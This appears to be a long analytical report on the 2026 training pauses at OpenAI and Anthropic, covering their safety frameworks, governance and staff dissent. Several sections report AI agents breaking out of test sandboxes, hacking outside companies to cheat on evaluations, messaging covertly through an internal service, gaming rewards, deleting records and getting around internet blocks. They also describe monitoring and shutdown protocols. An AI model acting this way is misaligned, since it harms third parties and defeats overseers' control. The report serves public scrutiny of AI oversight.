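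OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, "specified" lets OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard, before it has built any of the safeguards. The separate requirement for safeguards during development partly closes that gap, but they need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. The same phrase appears in the rules for the High level, and it is vague enough to fit any level of danger, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

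OpenAI had not written a standard for the Critical level. Its published examples of safeguards cover only the High level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had an obvious chance to do so in May 2026, when it published a separate document on complying with new laws in California and Europe. In that document, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and it had not revised the framework when Astra arrived.

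### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High. OpenAI had not rated either model Critical, yet the attack closely resembles the second route to that level. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that found new flaws and successfully attacked well-protected production systems without human direction. The attack might not count because many agents pooled their work, used login details that people had left exposed online,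 and started from a hacking exercise rather than a general goal. Even so, the pause trigger did not stop the models behind OpenAI's most serious known incident.

OpenAI had already interrupted these hacking tests once, on July 5, when it took an internal software service offline after the agents' activity crashed it. It restarted the tests two days later. The leaders handling the problem did not understand that agents had been using the service to message each other, although other staff had seen some of this in May. NASA's senior officials were similarly uninformed before the Challenger launch.

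The company acted much more forcefully once it connected its agents to the breach on July 20. It blocked the test and cut off research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

### When the first pause began

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. News reports gave the impression that the pause was starting then, or that it had started on August 7 with the first warning about Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described the company as pausing its frontier training efforts, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) traced the news to a pause that OpenAI had announced earlier that month over Astra's hacking ability.

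OpenAI's own wording suggests that the pause began earlier. Its August 18 announcement described the two-week pause in the past tense, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already resumed some smaller-scale training. If the pause was over by August 18, it must have begun by August 4. OpenAI added in September that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, so it most likely began between July 20 and August 4.

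Two other details fit this account. In the first week of August, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said at the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), published by Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' promises, counted OpenAI's September 25 training pause as its second in ten weeks, which would put the first in the second half of July.

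The date matters because OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of August 6. If the two-week figure is accurate, the first pause had already begun by then, and the company was responding to the breach rather than to its pause trigger. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That may well be true of the safeguards, some of which it needed for Astra anyway, but it is harder to believe of the pause.

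### From the first warning to release

OpenAI reached the trigger on August 7, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It did not mention that on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. The company disclosed this almost three weeks later, in the technical report, and noted that the two models had gone through different final training. Both statements are accurate, but the July 19 incident gave OpenAI some reason to worry about Astra's abilities more than two weeks before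 it announced its concern.

By August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads and the largest planned training run were still on hold. Other research and work on customer products continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described the pause as narrower than the word implies.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. The larger runs it had been holding back were for training future versions of Astra, so it was apparently working on a more powerful successor again four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical on September 1. It released Astra on September 3.

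By then OpenAI had evidence that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also set traps modeled on the July breach to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release. It released Astra despite finding that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

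The release came only 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that time was delay. It probably had an earlier target, because a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of "plans to delay the release".

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", which is not a halt in the ordinary sense. Axios reported that the framework required the company to "slow down" until it had the right safeguards. That fairly describes what OpenAI did, but the requirement in the framework's text is stricter.

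OpenAI can still argue that it kept its promise. The duty to halt applies when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding about Astra until September 1. The framework requires "extreme caution" and extra safeguards during development of a model that is only expected to reach Critical, and OpenAI applied both to Astra. By the time it made the finding, OpenAI had also described the protections it thought such a model needed. On this reading, it met the condition for ending the halt on the day the halt was due to begin.

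That reading is consistent with the text, but it means the pause trigger would almost never cause a pause. A developer can keep a model in the "cannot rule out" category, and continue developing it, until the safeguards are ready. A full halt would be most useful during that period, when the company suspects that the model is very dangerous and has not worked out how to contain it.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for taking 25 days. It had to run long expert exercises, and a hasty finding could have been wrong in either direction. It also gave safety research priority when it moved work into the more secure environments, and a complete halt would have stopped that research too. Its case is weaker because it did not publish a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet. On September 1 OpenAI listed two dangers it had to guard against, malicious users and a model acting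 on its own, and explained what it had done about each for Astra. It was still rewriting the framework when it released Astra.

### The price of monitoring and the 30-minute rule

The 20% overhead for OpenAI's expanded monitoring is a rough estimate, and the company says the overhead varies considerably between workloads. Forlini reported that experts consulted by Fortune put the cost of the computing power for investigating the breach at between $4 million and $15 million. These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost research time probably cost more, but OpenAI has not given a figure for it.

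The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools. Automated detectors look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

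Fortune (2026) described that pause as automatic. But according to OpenAI, people still have to order it, and a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases is a later goal.

In June, responders had let a suspicious test continue. The new rule may be the most useful change of the summer because it puts the burden of proof on people who want a run to continue. They have to show that the alarm is false, and they are supposed to stop the run if they are unsure. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch, by contrast, had to show that it was unsafe.

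The rule also means that an on-call engineer needs little courage to halt an expensive run, because following instructions is much easier than overruling a research team on a hunch. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI made that estimate by running the monitors on an attack it had already studied closely, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

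### The second pause

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI models, separately found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

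The second pause was broader than the first. Le Recul reported that it covered training, testing and tool use for OpenAI's most powerful models, whereas the company had continued smaller-scale work during the August pause. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

On September 29, the day of OpenAI's annual developer conference, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had also pulled the release of GPT-6.1. That was an especially bad day to withhold a new model, so the decision is fair evidence that OpenAI would accept a commercial cost. However, Le Recul complicates this evidence by reporting that OpenAI put a different model rated Critical online four days after the suspension, which would also be September 29.

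The pause ended on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That would put its start on September 20, not September 25. OpenAI may have stopped the work several days before it told the public, as it had in the summer, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Radar Digital also reported a more specific cause, that experimental models had found a way around a block on internet access. If this happened in September, the isolation OpenAI built after the first pause had failed within weeks, and the company would have had a strong reason to stop regardless of any questions about government websites.

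OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described moving frontier training into offline environments and having the company's strongest models attack them. Those models found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The exercise was meant to find such weaknesses, but the results also suggest how hard these models are to contain.

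OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, about seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1.

### Who asked for each step

OpenAI has explained why it took most of these steps but has seldom identified who proposed them.

| Step | What had just happened | Who asked for it or approved it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops the research model, July 20–25 | It links its agents to the breach | Security responders begin the shutdown; final approval unknown |
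| Two-week training pause, late July or early August | The breach becomes public | Unknown |
| Partial pause on Astra, August 7 | Tests and experts suggest it may be Critical | Unknown |
| Restart of the largest run, August 28 | OpenAI puts new security requirements in place | Unknown |
| Release of Astra, September 3 | OpenAI rates it Critical | Safety Advisory Group reviews; company leadership decides |
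| Second pause, announced September 25 | OpenAI discloses incidents on government websites | Unknown |
| OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1, by September 29 | The second pause | Unknown |

In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls and their impact. Overseeing a review is much weaker than ordering a halt, and there is no public evidence that the committee ordered or requested either pause. The two formal requests for delay that Zico Kolter described in court cannot have concerned these events, because he testified in the spring, before they happened.

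The Safety Advisory Group's role is even less clear. It should have advised on Astra's rating, and the framework allows it to handle an urgent risk on a fast track. In July, OpenAI promised to take the results of its review to the group and the committee. But it mentioned neither when it announced the August pauses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group demanded a halt, endorsed a decision executives had already made, or wanted longer pauses.

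Employees did much of the work behind the pauses. Security staff traced the breach and began shutting down the tests, and engineers such as Dalton publicly defended the slowdown. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented it to reporters and called for ways to coordinate such pacing "across labs and across countries". These actions don't show whether staff had to push reluctant executives. Employees also signed a letter during these months, but OpenAI did not cite staff pressure as a reason for the August pauses.

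The outside evaluators mostly came in after OpenAI had made a decision. OpenAI had already shut down the test when it brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike to examine the breach. Transluce is a possible exception, because its finding emerged around the time of the second pause.

Politicians were pressing OpenAI throughout. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing within days of the breach, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). By August, members of Congress were also promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Security researchers and executives wanted OpenAI to reveal more about what had gone wrong, Fortune (2026) reported. No official is known to have ordered a pause, but OpenAI made both of its pauses while under public scrutiny for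 something its agents had already done. It is therefore hard to tell how far it was motivated by concern about danger and how far by concern about its reputation. The partial pause on Astra is better evidence of concern about danger, since OpenAI acted on its own test results and could have kept them private.

### A working framework or improvised decisions

OpenAI argues that the framework worked. The company had written the threshold years before it needed it. When Astra came close, OpenAI told the public within a day, tightened security, delayed part of the work and released the model only when it judged the safeguards good enough. It pointed out that it had prepared similarly for the High level in biology in June 2025. The argument has some merit, because the rating was OpenAI's own judgment, and a company that cared only about speed could have decided that Astra fell just short of Critical.

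The opposing view is that OpenAI improvised its response. It had no written Critical standard to apply, and in August it conceded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It ended its pauses when it felt confident and gave outsiders no test they could check. The Rundown AI raised a similar objection to an essay in which Pachocki called for restraint across the industry. It argued that a workable agreement would need conditions for stopping and restarting, a definition of the work covered, rules about evidence, and somebody with authority to decide. OpenAI left most of these points vague in its own pauses.

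OpenAI improvised its decisions, as critics say, but this did not make it less cautious. Its pause trigger did not require it to stop training in late July, because it had not rated the research model Critical. Its duty to stop in September was not much clearer, because the framework requires a review of whether safeguards are sufficient when they don't work as expected, not a halt. In both cases OpenAI stopped more work than the written rules required, and this set it back far more than any late report would have. The pauses are some of the best evidence so far that a company can behave better when the danger is grave than its low-stakes record suggests.

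The pause is weaker evidence about internal checks, because no public evidence shows that such a check forced a decision on OpenAI's leadership. If executives chose the pause, they could also end it when they liked. On August 26 OpenAI wrote that its largest training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted the run two days later, saying only that new safety and security requirements were in place.

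## Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge and its 2026 training pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a written promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. In July and August, it paused some of its training even though that promise was no longer in force.

### The old wording and the new

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

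Anthropic kept a version of this promise in the policy that took effect in May 2025. The company said it would monitor each new model's abilities during pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3, a standard of protection against theft, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised to rehearse such a pause.

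This pause trigger was narrower than it sounds. Executives could approve quicker temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a threshold without similar protections. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, so the pause pledge soon required little more at that level. The pledge mattered more for higher levels, whose safeguards Anthropic had left largely undefined but had said it would specify before training a model that reached them.

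The version of February 24, 2026 separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Keeping catastrophic risk low is now mostly among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept only the two commitments to delay that depend on its competitors. The July policy's promise to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases is not in the February text, so Anthropic must have added it in one of the four revisions in between.

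### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models could pass the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the highest security levels alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

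An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

The argument about rivals is serious, and the 2025 footnote shows that Anthropic did not invent it in February. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, and it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A promise to pause matters most at that point. On the other hand, Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the next safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It said it rejected that option because it would undermine the policy's intent. OpenAI kept its strict wording about halting development but interpreted it in a way that required very little.

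### What the board and the Trust did

Under both versions of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust could therefore advise against dropping the pledge but could block this only through the directors it had appointed. Anthropic did not report the directors' votes, the Trust's advice or any dissent in its announcement. One board member publicly defended the change, preferring flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

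Silence from employees would mean somewhat more at Anthropic than it did at OpenAI in 2024, because the company had promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

The revision expanded some of the Trust's powers and reduced others. The Trust gained its veto over decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk. It can also declare that Anthropic has redacted a Risk Report too heavily, which forces an outside review if the report covers a model capable of greatly speeding up research. But under the 2025 policy, executives who decided to go ahead with a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards had to tell the board and the Trust before acting. Now the Trust usually learns of a decision afterward, when it may be too late to influence it.

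### The incidents

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found that its models had done something similar (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

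Reports differ on how many incidents there were. Anthropic announced three on July 30, covering six test runs. On September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it announced a fourth, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic had missed the fourth incident in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it in August while gathering material for an outside review. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

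| Model | What it did | When Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | September 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took data and deleted records | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | July 30 |
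| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped when it realized they were real | July 30 |

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fifth, separate case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, counted two incidents in late July, including the institute's. Anthropic may have caused the confusion by referring to "both incidents" in a later post, where it counted its first three incidents as one.

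The damage was small compared with the catastrophes that safety frameworks describe. The most serious known effect was access to several hundred rows of a company's data. But the earliest incident happened in January, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached by July 30 had noticed anything before the review.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. It withdrew that judgment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

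### What stopped and what resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review began and a week before the public knew of any incident. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes the other steps. Anthropic kept outside partners' tests of unreleased models on hold while it wrote new rules for them, and stopped its own tests only briefly. It also paused unreleased models' use of higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practice, for "several weeks".

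By August 31 both kinds of cybersecurity testing were running again. Anthropic's post and Reuters both confirm that outside tests had restarted, although Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reported that the company had not said when they would. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring.

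The company used the time to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. It also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It did not say what date the training pause began, how much training it covered or what it cost.

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, well before it knew of the incidents, although accounts of the pause often mention the transfer. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.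 Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

This is better evidence than the summer pause that internal checks strengthen as the stakes rise. A body inside the company saw the danger rising, demanded a burdensome response and got it without pressure from a scandal. The account is Anthropic's own, however, and outsiders cannot tell whether executives resisted. The effort also did not cover tests run by outside partners, where the incidents had already begun.

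### The claim that no pause was needed

On August 14, Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced a pause four days later, and for two weeks Anthropic looked like the less cautious company.

The training pause began after July 23 and was mostly over by August 31. If "several weeks" means at least three, the pause was under way on August 14 or had ended only a day or so earlier. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, present the two statements together without accusing Anthropic of contradicting itself.

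The training pause did not strictly contradict Anthropic's August 14 statement, because a company can believe that it has no need to stop its most capable models and still suspend some risky training tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it paused some environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, which is a more limited purpose than deciding whether a model is too dangerous to develop. But people who read the statement would not have guessed that any training had stopped. The statement also depended on Anthropic following its safeguards, and the summer had shown how easily a safeguard can be written down but not put into practice. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and nobody had checked it properly.

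### Four explanations

Internal concern best explains the first step, because Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of starting its search, when it could have finished the search quietly. It had also acted on smaller warnings twice earlier in the year, neither time after a public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

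The record is mixed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents. The reviewers were making minor, routine decisions and may not have imagined that these could matter outside the company.

OpenAI's example explains why Anthropic looked for incidents when it did. Without the Hugging Face disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for months longer. Anthropic is less likely to have copied OpenAI's training pause, because its own pause had probably been going on for some time when OpenAI announced one on August 18. That announcement could have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its pause, since doing so had become easier and even good for its reputation.

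Public pressure is harder to rule out. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for two weeks over cybersecurity, as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* reported, so the company had reason to expect another intervention. Nolan reported that an AI commentator known as Roon suggested a staff letter calling for a way to slow AI development had led to both companies' training pauses. The letter was a response to the incidents, so it probably came too late to explain the July 23 decision, but it could have affected the longer training pause. However, Amodei signed the letter himself, which makes it an unusual example of staff putting pressure on management.

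Anthropic probably chose a partial pause because it would cause little disruption. The company left much of its work untouched and soon resumed most of the rest. Gizmodo accused both companies of paying "lip service" to a slowdown while continuing to develop their models, as both prepared to go public. That criticism is too dismissive of the engineering work, and the April effort must have delayed Anthropic's products considerably. Still, the summer pause does not show that Anthropic would accept a long delay to a major model.

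### Judgment without a trigger

The July policy did not obviously require Anthropic to pause training, and the old pledge would not have required it either. The 2025 wording on pausing training concerned models that needed better protection against theft, but the problem in the summer was that models attacked outsiders from a poorly isolated test. The February revision therefore made no difference to the summer pause, so the pause can't show that the revision was harmless. Showing that would require a case in which a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, safeguards were not ready, and rivals were close behind.

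Someone would also have to recognize that the model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

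METR is investigating the hacking incidents in a separate project. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had much less access for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and gave Anthropic a veto over publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. An investigation after the fact can correct a company's account, but it can't make the company pause.

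Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic used its discretion to act cautiously in the summer and again in November, when Amodei held back new advanced models, but it could have chosen to carry on both times. Its posts of July 30 and August 31 mention neither the board nor the Trust, so there is no public sign that either would have objected.

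The missing trigger matters most to employees who might object. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could cite a sentence that required a pause, and report a violation if executives ignored it. Now, unless one of the two remaining commitments to delay applies, that employee has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the reasons to pause outweigh the drawbacks.

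## Staff letter, resignations and dismissals, July to October 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter saying that the world might need a way to slow AI development. One of them was Dario Amodei, whom a worried Anthropic employee would have to persuade to pause. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), soon listed 1,171 signers, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers included 394 people from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom the company had just dismissed.

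### A request that employers endorsed

The signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which the technology might improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might then need to buy time, they wrote, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow everyone at once. The signers asked only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

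The signatories did not specify the tools. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they also did not ask anyone to pause right away. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) described the letter as a call for a slowdown, which goes further than the text.

Besides Amodei, senior signatories included four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI in 2024, signed as employees of other companies. Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed the letter.

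It is hard to call the letter resistance, because the signers did not object to any particular company decision. They addressed their request to a government, and their own employers agreed with it.

The letter could still make later resistance easier. Schulman wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An OpenAI researcher who had worried in private could now see that the chief scientist was worried too. A manager would also find it harder to treat such a researcher as a crank.

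The letter could also give executives an excuse not to slow down. An executive could sincerely sign it and carry on at full speed until governments acted, and Anthropic had used similar reasoning about competitors in February when it withdrew its pause pledge. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training on their own that summer, so competitive pressure evidently still allowed short, partial pauses.

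It is unclear whether the letter helped cause those pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, described them as partly a response to growing concern among researchers. But she also reported that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28. Only a month earlier, 394 of its employees had warned that progress could get out of control. They had not asked OpenAI to hold back any model, however, so the training did not go against their request.

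### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 7 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a long public post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was not on a safety team. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face attack had contributed to his decision.

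Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to build advanced AI first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. If he is right about Anthropic, the hopeful hypothesis has a serious problem, because it assumes that people who recognize a grave danger will be more willing to stop, and Anthropic's staff concluded that they should hurry.

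Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Anthropic's staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team and said he was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

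Nolan thought these replies set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. Writing them took more nerve than signing a letter with a thousand other people, because Hubinger and Marks each wrote under their own name about their employer's failings when Anthropic was reportedly weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. But neither is reported to have asked Anthropic to stop anything, and both stayed in their jobs.

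Hubinger's estimate also wasn't very different from older ones. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger is somewhat more pessimistic, because his figure covers only the next decade. Still, what senior employees are willing to say in public may have changed more since 2022 than how dangerous they think AI is.

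### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that this approach inevitably leads to failures, which become more serious as the technology becomes more capable. He cited OpenAI's inability to control its AI during testing as an example.

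Trial and error is a sensible way to handle decisions that are easy to reverse, such as OpenAI's release of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Robinson objects that a company that learns this way needs something to go wrong first. If OpenAI discovers the weaknesses in its safeguards only when they fail, its history of quickly correcting small mistakes gives little reassurance about a mistake it can't undo.

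The word "inevitable" may be too strong. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of its own tests, before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. But most of the safeguards OpenAI introduced that summer followed an attack, which is the pattern Robinson described.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. He criticized how OpenAI operates, which is harder to fix than a problem caused by a few reckless managers.

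### OpenAI's case against three safety researchers

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and, according to their letter, had coined the term "pacing".

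All three cared about monitorability, or how easily people can follow an AI model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a person or another model can check it for signs of danger. In July 2025 the three had co-authored a paper arguing that this safeguard was useful but might not last, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Astra gave them more reason to worry, because its reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Korbak had helped look for the cause.

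OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later said there was a pattern of misconduct that went beyond contact with an outside evaluation group. On October 9 it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) noted that the company had not directly answered TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken.

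Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarized a second Wall Street Journal report, published on October 22. According to the report, OpenAI had begun looking for a leak after a September article in The Information about Astra's design. It suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. Security staff called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI did not consider Signal an approved service, but it said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

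A company in OpenAI's position has good reasons to investigate. The design of its best model is one of its most valuable secrets, and disappearing messages destroy records that could show what someone shared. Free Press Journal also mentions the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the security team had reason to be nervous. But people use disappearing messages for many reasons. Ilya Sutskever, for example, sent the board his 2023 document about Sam Altman in a similar way because he feared a leak.

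### The researchers' replies, and what could test them

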